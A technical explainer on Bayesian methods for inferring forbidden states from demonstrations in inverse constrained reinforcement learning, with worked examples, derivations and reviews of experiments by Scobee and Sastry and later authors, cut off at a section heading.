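# How Bayesian constraint inference models the demonstrator

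## Inferring what was forbidden from what was done

Bayesian constraint inference is a family of machine-learning methods for working out which states or actions were off limits to someone, the demonstrator, from a record of their behaviour. The observer knows the demonstrator's surroundings and goal but not the prohibitions. From the routes the demonstrator takes and the ones they pass up, the observer computes how probable each possible list of prohibitions is. The methods belong to a wider field, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which usually aims to let robots or other automated agents learn rules that nobody has managed to write down.

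*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the gap between cars merging on a highway as an example of such a rule. The gap can be short in slow, dense traffic but must be longer in fast traffic and bad weather. A formula for the right gap would be hard to write, but competent drivers roughly follow one every day, and an observer can record their driving.

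### The task and the constraint set

Bayesian constraint inference models the task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function that assigns a number to states or actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. One run through the task produces a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states visited and actions taken. Its total reward R(ξ) is the sum of the rewards along the way, sometimes with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor.

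A constraint set C contains the states, actions or state-action pairs that the demonstrator may not use. The nominal task is the environment and reward without C. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a generic model of a car that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, C adds the legal speed limit of 100 km/h and the engine's maximum acceleration of 4 m/s². The observer does not need to know whether a constraint comes from law or engineering.

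A permitted trajectory (the papers say "feasible") is one that is possible in the environment and includes nothing in C. If C rules out every action in some state, a demonstrator who obeys C will also avoid that state, at least when actions have deterministic outcomes. Scobee and Sastry therefore add to C every action that is certain to lead to such a state, and repeat this step until C stops changing.

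Under a hard constraint, violations have probability zero. One could instead drop C and give the forbidden state a very bad reward, and in a single environment the two approaches may predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ when the task changes. Liu and colleagues describe a shortest route worth 10 that passes through a certain state, and a second route worth 9 that avoids it. An expert always takes the second. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of 1.5 would explain this, since the penalty reduces the value of the shortest route to 8.5. If the value of the second route then drops to 8, an agent that learned the penalty takes the shortest route, while an agent that learned the ban still avoids the state.

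### An example with three routes

In a small example task, three routes lead from a start to a goal. One goes through cell x (reward −2), another through cell y (−3), and the third through cell z (−5). Moves always succeed and nothing else carries a reward, so a route's total reward is the reward of x, y or z, whichever it goes through. The demonstrator always takes the route through y.

It is slightly odd that the demonstrator never takes the route through x, which is one unit better than the route they choose. They also avoid z, but z is the worst of the three routes, and most people would avoid it even without a rule.

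### Why the reward is usually given

A ban on x would explain the choice of y, but so would a mistake in our assumed reward. If x were really worth −4 to the demonstrator, y would be the best route even without a ban. No amount of watching this demonstrator in this task can show which explanation is right. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older, related method, assumes that there is no unknown constraint and learns the reward. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which takes the reward as available and learns the constraint.

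Researchers assume a fixed reward mostly for practical reasons. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, and that fixing the reward makes the remaining problem identifiable. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) lists this assumption among its limitations and adds that learning both the reward and the constraint requires some way to prefer one combination over another.

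Scobee and Sastry describe two ways to obtain the known reward. The observer can write down a generic aim, such as reaching the goal in the least time, or learn the reward from an earlier period when the constraint was absent. They tested the second method on recordings of people walking. They fitted a reward to walks across an empty floor, then looked for an obstacle in walks from 16 volunteers who had to get round one. This method is more reassuring because it ties the reward to how people actually moved. With either method, the observer can mistake an error in the reward for a constraint.

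Some researchers have tried to infer constraints without assuming that the reward is known. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, object that real data come from people who want different things. City drivers share the speed limits and lane boundaries, but one wants the shortest route and another the prettier one. The method groups unlabelled trajectories, fits a reward to each group, and looks for one constraint set that all the groups share. This helps because a cell that people with different tastes all avoid is a better candidate for a forbidden one. A known reward is still the usual starting point, though. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how the environment responds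 to actions, but still take the reward as known in their main setting.

### Bayes' rule for constraints

Write D for the demonstrations. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each constraint set in the light of them:

P(C | D) ∝ P(D | C) P(C)

The prior P(C) is the probability that the observer assigns to C before seeing any demonstrations. It can include outside knowledge, such as that short lists of prohibitions are more common than long ones. The likelihood P(D | C) is the probability that the demonstrator would have produced these demonstrations if C were the true constraint set. The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then divides by the sum of this product over all candidate sets so that the probabilities add to one. The result is the posterior P(C | D).

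In the three-route task there are eight possible sets of forbidden cells. The demonstrator has used y, so under a hard constraint every set that contains y has likelihood zero and drops out. Four candidates remain, and they start out equal:

| Constraint set C | Routes still permitted | Prior P(C) |
|---|---|---|
| none | through x, y or z | 1/4 |
| {x} | through y or z | 1/4 |
| {z} | through x or y | 1/4 |
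| {x, z} | through y | 1/4 |

Often we want to know whether driving through a single cell, such as x, is forbidden. The marginal probability that x is forbidden is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the sets that forbid it, which here are {x} and {x, z}.

Scobee and Sastry make the common choice of giving every set the same prior probability. The posterior is then proportional to the likelihood, so the most probable set is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. But two of the four sets forbid x and two forbid z, so each of these cells has a prior probability of one half of being forbidden, which is very high for most floors and roads.

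The number of sets also grows fast. Scobee and Sastry's nine-by-nine test grid has 81 cells and therefore 2⁸¹ possible sets of forbidden cells, about 2.4 × 10²⁴. That is too many to list, so researchers draw samples from the posterior, approximate it with a simpler distribution, or look only for the most probable set.

### Why the likelihood needs a model of choice

The probability of a trajectory under a constraint set has three kinds of factor in it:

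P(ξ | C) = P(s₀) × ∏ₜ π_C(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here s₀ is the starting state, and π_C is the demonstrator's policy under C, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The product over time steps t includes the probability of each action and of the state transition that follows. The probabilities of the starting state and the transitions do not depend on C, so they cancel when the observer compares one constraint set with another. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same cancellation to learn rewards. Only π_C is left, so the observer must assume something about how the demonstrator chooses actions in order to compute a likelihood and learn about C from the demonstrations.

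In the three-route example, the same trips through y can support different conclusions about what is forbidden, depending on how the demonstrator chooses. If the demonstrator always takes the best permitted route, a single trip through y proves that x is forbidden, because otherwise they would have gone through x. It gives no information about z, which they would have ignored whether or not it was permitted. If the demonstrator instead picks among the permitted routes at random, without regard to reward, repeated trips through y are equally strong evidence against x and z. Real demonstrators presumably fall somewhere in between.

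An unvisited state is evidence of a constraint only to the extent that the demonstrator would otherwise have gone there. In a test by Scobee and Sastry, the demonstrator starts in the bottom-left corner of a nine-by-nine grid and the goal is in the bottom-right. One of the true constraints forbids diagonal moves up and to the left. None of the 100 demonstrations contained such a move, but the algorithm did not infer the ban. It was right not to, because the model predicted almost no such moves with or without the ban. Someone heading right along the bottom of a grid has almost no reason to move up and left.

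Even when a method models how the demonstrator chooses, it can also mistake unvisited states for forbidden ones, particularly when there are few demonstrations. Shah and colleagues ran their method on a six-by-six grid with 20 trajectories, half from an expert who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. It correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither expert had happened to visit.

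The simplest usable assumption is that the demonstrator optimises perfectly. A 2018 method by Glen Chou and colleagues, which Scobee and Sastry discuss, samples trajectories with higher reward than the demonstrated one and infers that each must include something forbidden. Zhang and colleagues still use a version of this idea: they generate higher-reward alternatives close to the demonstrations and treat them as synthetic examples of violations. The reasoning is sound if the demonstrator is optimal. However, Scobee and Sastry point out that the 2018 method gives no principled way to rank the constraints that could each explain the demonstration. Strict optimality also excludes a person who knows about a better route but doesn't take it on a particular day.

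Most Bayesian work therefore assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value. The demonstrator chooses at random when the rationality parameter β is zero, and approaches perfect optimisation as β grows.

### Where the method came from

The models of choice used in constraint inference come from earlier work on inferring rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning has always had an ambiguity problem. The standard example is that a reward of zero everywhere makes every possible behaviour optimal. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to accept the ambiguity and describe it with a probability distribution. In their four-state example, a large reward at any one of three states would explain the same policy, so an algorithm that returns a single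 reward has to choose arbitrarily. Their method updates a prior over reward functions, using the expert's actions as evidence. It assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely, with a parameter for how much the observer trusts the expert's ability, so the expert need not be infallible.

A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied an exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions. Among all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrations on average, they chose the one that adds no further assumptions. Under this distribution, paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. They used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, to learn what drivers care about when they pick a route.

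Scobee and Sastry (preprint 2019, ICLR 2020) used this distribution, but held the reward fixed and searched for the constraint set that made the demonstrations most likely. Their method adds constraints greedily, one at a time, and returns a single set without assigning probabilities to the alternatives.

*Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar), presented at a workshop in 2021, introduced BICRL, the usual reference for a full posterior over sets of forbidden states. The journal version, *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022), exaggerates slightly when it states that earlier work had considered only a single point estimate of the constraints. Scobee and Sastry had already cited a 2018 method that computes posterior probabilities for logical specifications such as "avoid the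 obstacles and reach the goal", and Liu and colleagues also list a 2019 method by Park and colleagues as Bayesian.

A posterior over constraints is worth the extra effort because demonstrations seldom have a single explanation. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one expert path that any of three different forbidden regions would explain. A planner given only one of these regions will treat the other two as safe to enter. With the posterior, it can avoid a cell that is probably but not certainly forbidden, or request another demonstration where the constraints are most uncertain. Papadimitriou and colleagues give both uses as reasons for computing the posterior.

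## The maximum-entropy likelihood over permitted trajectories

Scobee and Sastry treat the demonstrator as choosing a whole trajectory at once. They apply the exponential rule of Ziebart and colleagues to the permitted trajectories and give all others probability zero:

P(ξ | C) = exp(βR(ξ)) · 1[ξ permitted] / Z(C)

The indicator 1[ξ permitted] is one if C permits ξ and zero otherwise. The partition function Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted trajectories up to some maximum length, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. The formula is exact only if every action has a deterministic outcome, since otherwise the demonstrator can choose actions but not the whole trajectory. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) uses a different likelihood to extend the method to random outcomes.

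In the three-route task with β = 1, the exponentiated rewards are 0.1353 for the route through x, 0.0498 for y and 0.0067 for z. Their sum is Z(∅) = 0.1919, where the empty set ∅ means no constraint. Dividing each exponentiated reward by this sum gives the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator takes that route, which is 0.705 for x, 0.259 for y and 0.035 for z. If x is forbidden, its term drops out of the sum, leaving Z({x}) = 0.0565. The demonstrator then takes y with probability 0.881 and z with probability 0.119.

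### Where the exponential comes from

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for choosing a probability distribution when the known facts do not settle one. Suppose the observer knows only which trajectories are permitted and what reward the demonstrator earns on average. Many distributions would fit these facts. One might put all its weight on two trajectories whose rewards happen to average out correctly, but the observer has no grounds for singling out those two. Under the rule, the observer chooses the distribution with the largest entropy, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), which is the most evenly spread one with the right average.

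To find it, we maximise the entropy with one multiplier, β, for the average reward and another, λ, for the requirement that the probabilities add to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero gives

−log P(ξ) − 1 + βR(ξ) + λ = 0

so P(ξ) is proportional to exp(βR(ξ)), and Z(C) does the job of λ. Ziebart and colleagues matched the averages of many features instead of a single reward, among them the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. The same steps then produce one multiplier per feature, and those multipliers are the learned reward weights.

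The result is less neutral than its derivation suggests, because it assumes that banning one route leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The ratio between the probabilities of two permitted routes depends only on the difference in their rewards, so x is always e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as y, and y is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as z. If x is banned, its probability is divided between y and z in the proportions they already had. People need not behave this way. For example, a driver who finds the motorway closed may well take whichever road runs closest to it, even if the other alternatives are just as fast.

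Scobee and Sastry also hold β fixed by folding it into the reward and using the same reward for every candidate C. Maximum entropy does not require this, because matching the average reward separately under each C would give a different β each time. Keeping β fixed assumes that a constraint changes the demonstrator's options but not how carefully they choose among them.

The principle also leaves open where the randomness comes from. Scobee and Sastry attribute it to the demonstrators, whom they describe as noisily optimal. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula but attributes the randomness to the observer's uncertainty about the demonstrator's exact reward. The choice between these readings makes no difference for a single trajectory, but it matters a good deal for repeated trips by one person.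 If the person chooses afresh each time, twenty trips through y are twenty pieces of evidence, but if they have a settled liking for y that the observer does not know about, the second trip adds very little to the first.

### What one demonstration is worth

Scobee and Sastry treat the demonstrations as independent, so the likelihood of n of them is a product:

P(D | C) = ∏ᵢ exp(βR(ξᵢ)) · 1[ξᵢ permitted] / Z(C)ⁿ

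C enters the likelihood only through the indicators and Z(C). If any demonstration touches C, its indicator is zero and so is the whole product, which is a strict rule for data that contain occasional mistakes. If all the demonstrations comply, every indicator is one and C matters only through Z(C). The exponentiated rewards of the demonstrations are the same for every C, so they cancel when we compare two constraint sets.

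It remains to find Z(C). It is the part of Z(∅) that survives when the trajectories that touch C drop out. Dividing each surviving term by Z(∅) turns it into the probability of that trajectory for an unconstrained demonstrator. The surviving terms therefore add up to the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would have complied with C by accident:

Z(C) / Z(∅) = 1 − p

where p is the probability that this demonstrator would have broken C. The likelihood ratio between C and no constraint is then

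P(D | C) / P(D | ∅) = (1 / (1 − p))ⁿ

Each compliant demonstration multiplies the odds for constraint C by 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would have violated C. Suppose C bans a cell. If an unconstrained demonstrator would have entered the cell half the time, each trip that avoids it doubles the odds of the ban. If they would have entered it one time in a hundred, each such trip raises the odds by about one per cent, and doubling them takes about 69 trips.

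The reward of the observed trajectory cancels, so a trip through z multiplies the odds for {x} against no constraint by 3.39, exactly as a trip through y does. This may seem odd, since one would usually expect a poorer route to be stronger evidence that a better one was forbidden. The trip through z is still stronger evidence that x is forbidden, because it leaves the set {x, y} possible, and under that set the trip has probability 1. After one trip through z, the probability that x is forbidden is 0.93, compared with 0.78 after one trip through y.

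### The three routes again

For {x}, p is 0.705, so each trip through y multiplies the odds of {x} relative to no constraint by 3.39. For {z}, p is 0.035 and the factor is 1.036. For {x, z}, p is 0.741 and the factor is 3.85. With equal priors, the posterior changes as follows.

| Trips through y | none | {x} | {z} | {x, z} | x forbidden | z forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
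| 1 | 0.108 | 0.366 | 0.112 | 0.415 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.346 | 0.001 | 0.652 | 0.998 | 0.65 |
| 20 | under 0.001 | 0.073 | under 0.001 | 0.927 | over 0.999 | 0.93 |

After five trips, the observer is nearly certain that x is off limits. Evidence about z accumulates more slowly because most people would avoid that cell anyway, but by twenty trips the observer is 93% sure that it is off limits too.

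A factor of 1.036 per trip is too small to explain this, since it only doubles the odds over twenty trips. The rest comes from the observer becoming confident that x is forbidden. The relevant comparison is then between {x} and {x, z}, and a demonstrator barred only from x would go through z on 12% of trips, rather than the 3.5% expected when x is allowed. Avoiding z is therefore stronger evidence of a ban on z, and each further trip that avoids it multiplies the odds of that ban by 1.135.

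Stocking, McPherson and colleagues give a shortcut that misses this effect. They assume that there is at most one constraint, the most likely candidate, and apply Bayes' rule to it alone:

P(C | D) = P(C) / (P(C) + (1 − p)ⁿ (1 − P(C)))

The printed version has a minus sign in the denominator, which would give probabilities above one. Applied to z with a prior of one half, the shortcut gives 0.67 after twenty trips, far below 0.93. The paper acknowledges the limitation and notes that computing the probabilities of all possible constraints together quickly becomes intractable.

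### Why larger constraint sets fit better

Adding an unvisited cell to a constraint set that is compatible with the demonstrations never lowers the likelihood. No demonstration touches the new cell, so the indicators stay at one. The new constraint may exclude some trajectories from Z, which can only make Z smaller. Repeating this step until no unvisited cell remains therefore gives the set with the highest likelihood, which forbids every cell the demonstrators did not visit. Scobee and Sastry note that if every set of state-action pairs is a candidate, the best one always forbids every pair missing from the demonstrations.

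In the three-route task, {x, z} is the most probable set of forbidden cells from the first trip onwards. An observer who reports only the most probable set would therefore declare z forbidden after seeing one trip through y. The full posterior is much less certain, giving a probability of 0.53 that z is forbidden at that point. For every set that permits an unvisited cell such as z, there is a matching set that also forbids that cell and fits at least as well. With equal priors, the probability that a cell is forbidden therefore cannot fall below one half until somebody visits it.

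Bayesian models of concept learning have the same property, which psychologists call the size principle. Suppose somebody draws 3, 7, 2 and 9 at random from an unknown range, which might be 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. Each draw is ten times as probable under the narrower range, so the four draws favour it by 10,000 to one. In general, if a hypothesis covers a set of equally likely examples, the probability of each example is one divided by the size of the set. If two sets both contain all the examples, the smaller set therefore has the higher likelihood, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples.

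In constraint inference, the set of permitted trajectories replaces the range, and Z(C) replaces its size. Z(C) is a count that gives more weight to trajectories with higher reward. At β = 0 the weights are equal and the two principles coincide. But the smallest permitted set leaves the largest forbidden set, so a preference for small sets, which looks cautious in concept learning, favors inferring more prohibitions here.

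The size principle holds under what psychologists call strong sampling, in which the examples are drawn from the set itself. Under weak sampling, the examples come from somewhere else and the learner is then told that they belong to the set. All hypotheses that contain the examples then fit equally well, however many examples there are. Suppose a dispatcher always sends a delivery driver through y without checking the rules. The driver's trips are weak samples, so learning that they were legal shows that y is permitted but doesn't change what the learner believes about x and z. The trajectory likelihood assumes strong sampling, with a demonstrator who considered every permitted route and could have taken any of them.

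People seem to apply the size principle less strictly. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed it more often when strong sampling was explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but not consistently even then.

### Keeping the constraint set small

Scobee and Sastry consider three solutions to the problem. One is to allow only constraints from a library of plausible candidates, which works if somebody already knows roughly what to look for. Another is to penalise constraint sets by size, which in Bayesian terms is a prior. If each cell has a prior probability of 0.1 of being forbidden, the demonstrations must favour a ban by a likelihood ratio of more than nine to one before the ban becomes more probable than not. In the three-route task, the ban on x passes that threshold after two trips, and the ban on z,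 given the ban on x, only after eighteen. Scobee and Sastry did not pursue the size penalty because there would be too many combinations to search.

They chose the third way, which is to build up the set one constraint at a time and stop early. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature (a property that certain state-action pairs share, such as the colour of a tile). The algorithm repeats the following steps:

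1. For each candidate, compute the probability p′ that a demonstrator who obeys the constraints found so far would break it.
2. Discard the candidates that any demonstration breaks, and pick the remaining one with the highest p′.
3. If adding it would improve the fit by more than a threshold, add it and go back to the first step. Otherwise stop.

Even a small grid has an enormous number of trajectories. With eight moves per cell and a limit of 20 moves, there could be up to 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸. In the first step, the algorithm avoids listing them by working backwards from the end, as Ziebart and colleagues did. For each cell, it computes the sum of exponentiated rewards over all ways of continuing. To do this, it adds up the same sums for the cells one permitted move ahead and multiplies the total by the cell's own factor. On an 81-cell grid, this takes about 13,000 small calculations for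 20 moves. The sums give the probability of each move, and a forward pass uses these probabilities to compute where the demonstrator is likely to be after each move.

Scobee and Sastry had to change the forward pass, which originally computed the average number of times a trajectory visits a cell. Banning a cell eliminates every trajectory that visits it, whether once or many times, so their version computes the proportion of trajectories that visit the cell at least once.

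Choosing constraints greedily, one at a time, can miss the best combination. Finding that combination is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. After i rounds, however, the greedy method is guaranteed to have eliminated at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i constraints would eliminate. That is all of it for one constraint, three quarters for two and about two thirds for six. The guarantee covers how much behaviour the constraints rule out, but it does not ensure that they are correct.

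The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over trajectories is from the one in the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry preferred it to the likelihood because the likelihood of a data set depends on how many demonstrations there are. For compliant demonstrations, the reduction in KL divergence from adding a constraint works out at

−log(1 − p′)

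which is the logarithm of the 1/(1 − p) factor for a single demonstration. Their threshold of 0.1 therefore has a plain meaning, assuming natural logarithms. The algorithm adds a constraint only if it expects a demonstrator to break it on more than about 9.5% of trips.

This expression does not include the number of demonstrations, so the threshold stays the same however much data comes in. In the three-route task, the algorithm first adds x, which reduces the divergence by 1.22. The reduction for z is then 0.127, just above the threshold, so the algorithm adds z as well. It adds both constraints whether it has seen one trip through y or twenty. With a threshold of 0.13, it would stop at x even after a thousand trips through y. The posterior, by contrast, moves from 0.53 towards certainty as the trips accumulate. I think this sensitivity to the amount of data is an advantage, although Scobee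 and Sastry designed their rule to avoid it.

Shah and colleagues use the same likelihood, greedy search and threshold, but they apply the threshold to the total gain in log-likelihood instead of the KL reduction, and describe the two rules as mathematically equivalent. The total gain is the KL reduction multiplied by the number of demonstrations, so with their 20 trajectories, a constraint needs only a twentieth of the KL reduction to meet the same threshold. This may partly explain why their method marked ordinary unvisited tiles as forbidden.

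### The grid experiment

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on simulated demonstrators in the nine-by-nine grid. Demonstrators could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and the reward was minus the distance travelled. The true constraints included forbidden cells, forbidden moves and a forbidden feature. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm selected six constraints, first the feature, then a move, then cells. All six were true constraints. It left out the ban on up-left diagonal moves, as its threshold requires.

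*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) uses a later version of the same grid, with a penalty of 4 points for a straight move and 4√2 for a diagonal one. At β = 1, these penalties make a route with one unnecessary straight step about 55 times less probable under the trajectory formula than the same route without it.

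Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, with ten independent draws for each setting. The false positive rate, the proportion of selected constraints that were not true ones, rose as they lowered the threshold and fell as they added demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit to the demonstrations was excellent but the false positive rate was high. They chose a threshold of 0.1 as a good balance.

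The 1/(1 − p) rule explains both trends. A harmless cell becomes a false positive only if no demonstrator passes through it, which is less likely with more demonstrations. If the model is otherwise right, the probability that all n demonstrations miss a harmless cell exactly at the threshold d is e^(−dn). At d = 0.1, that probability is 0.37 for ten demonstrations and about 0.00005 for a hundred.

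Both this calculation and the experiment rely on demonstrators who behave as the model assumes. Scobee and Sastry drew their simulated trajectories from the same maximum-entropy distribution that the algorithm uses to interpret them. The test shows that the search and the stopping rule work, but it does not show whether people choose their routes this way.

### Sixteen people and an obstacle

The walking experiment comes closer to that question. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot-square cells and mapped the recorded walks of the 16 volunteers onto them. They used the reward fitted to walks across the empty floor, kept the threshold at 0.1 and considered only bans on cells.

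The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It did not mark every cell the obstacle covered, but the cells it did mark made visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three empty cells. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but risked more such errors.

In his doctoral thesis, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee (2020) looked more closely at the three spurious cells. He compared the walks that the model predicts under the true obstacle with those predicted under the inferred constraints. Under the inferred constraints, more of the predicted walks passed to the left of the obstacle, which matched the volunteers' walks better. He concluded that the algorithm was maximising the likelihood as intended, and that some bias missing from the model may have influenced how people walked.

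This is plausible, and it would clearly show the danger of fixing the reward. If people share a habit of passing on the left and the reward has no term for it, the model can account for the habit only by forbidding some of the floor on the right. But the better fit is limited evidence of a bias. Adding unvisited cells to a constraint set never worsens the fit, so spurious constraints would also improve it if the volunteers had gone left by chance. Sixteen people may be too few to distinguish a shared habit from chance.

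### Continuous movement

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a finite list of states and actions, but arms, cars and pendulums move continuously. To apply it to such systems, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues divided the continuous space into cells in 2021. For each cell and action, they simulated the real dynamics for a short time from the cell's centre and recorded where the system ended up. They also recorded every candidate region it crossed, so that a simulated demonstrator could not jump over a forbidden region between two time steps.

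One test used a pendulum that had to reach a given angle and speed within five seconds using as little torque as possible. The candidate constraints were 100 equal regions of angle and speed, one of which was actually forbidden. With a suitable time step, the forbidden region ranked among the five most likely after nine demonstrations, even when the approximation had only 100 cells.

The regions had to be of similar size for the ranking to be fair. Stocking and colleagues explain that a larger region can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's suboptimal behaviour. It has a higher p simply because more trajectories pass through it. The size principle therefore also applies to single constraints, and a larger region tends to rank higher as long as no demonstration enters it.

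They had a medical use in mind for the method. People with low back pain may avoid joint positions that hurt, and a record of someone standing up from a chair might reveal which ones. As a first step, they simulated a variable-length pendulum, a common simplified model of that movement. The true constraint straddled the boundaries between candidate regions, and five demonstrations were enough for the two top-ranked regions to line up well with it. They did not test the method on patients.

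Dividing the space into cells becomes impractical in high dimensions because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, therefore estimated p by sampling. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to behave like an unconstrained maximum-entropy demonstrator, ran it many times, and counted how often it entered each candidate region. For the pendulum they used 10,000 runs per task. The chance that an estimated p is off by more than 0.02 is then under one in a thousand by a standard bound, not counting any error in the network itself.

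When the demonstrator is close to optimal, nearly all the samples follow the best route, so they provide little information about what a constrained demonstrator would do instead. Stocking and colleagues therefore sample from a noisier demonstrator, with a lower β, and reweight each trajectory by the exponential of its reward times the difference in β.

On the pendulum, the new method did about as well as the old one when the forbidden region was near the stable resting position. It did better when the region was where the pendulum is unstable and small errors from discretizing the space grow quickly.

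Because the rewards of the demonstrations cancel, Stocking and colleagues can do all this sampling and rank the candidate regions by p before observing a demonstration. When a demonstration arrives, they eliminate the regions it enters, and the highest-ranked region left is the most likely constraint. This is fast enough to use while the demonstrator is still moving.

In one test, a person steered a one-tenth-scale car by remote control around an obstacle in the right-hand lane. The candidate constraints were 28 stretches of road, 14 in each lane. From a single demonstration, the method picked the stretch closest to the obstacle in three cases out of seven. In the other four, the driver had left the lane slightly earlier than necessary, and the method picked the stretch next to the closest one. The likelihood has no separate term for a safety margin, so the empty road the driver left in front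 of the obstacle counted as evidence that this stretch was forbidden.

All of these methods choose from a predefined list of candidates. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, but it uses deep reinforcement learning to train a function that can evaluate any continuous state and action, rather than choosing from a list. Stocking and colleagues point out that this training needs the demonstrations throughout, so the observer cannot do most of the computation beforehand. With a list, the observer can also check how a specific constraint ranks.

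## Which forbidden states the demonstrations can reveal

Under a hard constraint, one visit proves that a cell is allowed. Evidence that an unvisited cell is forbidden accumulates quickly if the cell is tempting, like x, and slowly if it is not, like z. For some cells it never accumulates. Suppose a storeroom has one door, and the observer already knows that the doorway is forbidden. No permitted trajectory reaches the storeroom, so forbidding it too removes nothing from the partition function Z(C). The likelihood is the same with or without the extra ban, so Bayes' rule leaves the observer's belief about the storeroom unchanged. If the prior gives each cell an independent 0.1 chance of being forbidden, the storeroom stays at 0.1 however many demonstrations the observer sees. A prior under which forbidden cells tend to clump together would give a higher probability, but the increase would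 come from the prior, not from the demonstrations.

### Several cells on one route

In the three-route task, x was a single cell, so forbidding x and blocking the route were the same thing. If we replace x with a row of k cells that the demonstrator must cross one after another, and keep the route's total reward at −2, each cell can be forbidden separately, which gives 2ᵏ combinations. Only the combination with no forbidden cells leaves the route open. The other 2ᵏ − 1 all close it, so they permit the same trajectories and have the same Z(C). They therefore give any demonstrations the same probability, which makes them likelihood-equivalent, and no amount of data from this task can separate them.

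With a uniform prior, trips through y gradually eliminate the combination that leaves the route open, while the others stay equal to each other. Any particular cell is forbidden in 2ᵏ⁻¹ of the remaining combinations, so its marginal probability tends to

2ᵏ⁻¹ / (2ᵏ − 1)

For two cells this is 2/3, and five trips are enough to reach it. By then the probability that the route is blocked is over 0.999.

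If each cell instead has an independent prior probability q of being forbidden, the limit is q / (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ). The table compares the uniform prior with q = 0.1.

| Cells in the row | Route blocked, uniform prior, before any trips | Each cell, uniform prior, after many trips | Route blocked, q = 0.1, before any trips | Each cell, q = 0.1, after many trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
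| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The uniform prior is odd for long rows because, with ten cells, it makes the observer 99.9% sure that the route is blocked before anyone has moved. The prior with q = 0.1 is more reasonable, but its result looks stranger. After many trips, the observer is almost certain that the route is blocked but gives each cell on it only a 15% chance of being forbidden.

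### Reading a map of marginal probabilities

A natural way to show a posterior is a map shaded by each cell's marginal probability, but such a map can be badly misleading about a row. If the observer marks only cells above 0.9, the ten-cell row looks open. With the uniform prior, its cells are at 0.50, the same as a storeroom about which there is no evidence.

A planner that treats the marginals as independent makes a similar mistake. With q = 0.1 and ten cells, it would multiply ten factors of about 0.85 and conclude that the route has a 19% chance of being clear, when the chance under the full posterior is close to zero. The planner can get the correct probability that the route is blocked by adding up the posterior probability of every constraint set that forbids at least one cell on it. An observer who has drawn samples from the posterior can estimate this probability as the fraction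 of samples in which the route is blocked.

A cell's probability can also fall without anyone visiting it. In the row of two cells, each at 2/3, people doing another task might have a strong reason to cross the first cell but always go round it. The first cell's probability would then rise towards one. Because a ban on that cell is enough to explain why nobody uses the x route, the second cell's probability would drop back to its prior of 1/2. If people do cross the first cell, the second must block the route, so its probability goes to one.

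### The edge of an obstacle and its interior

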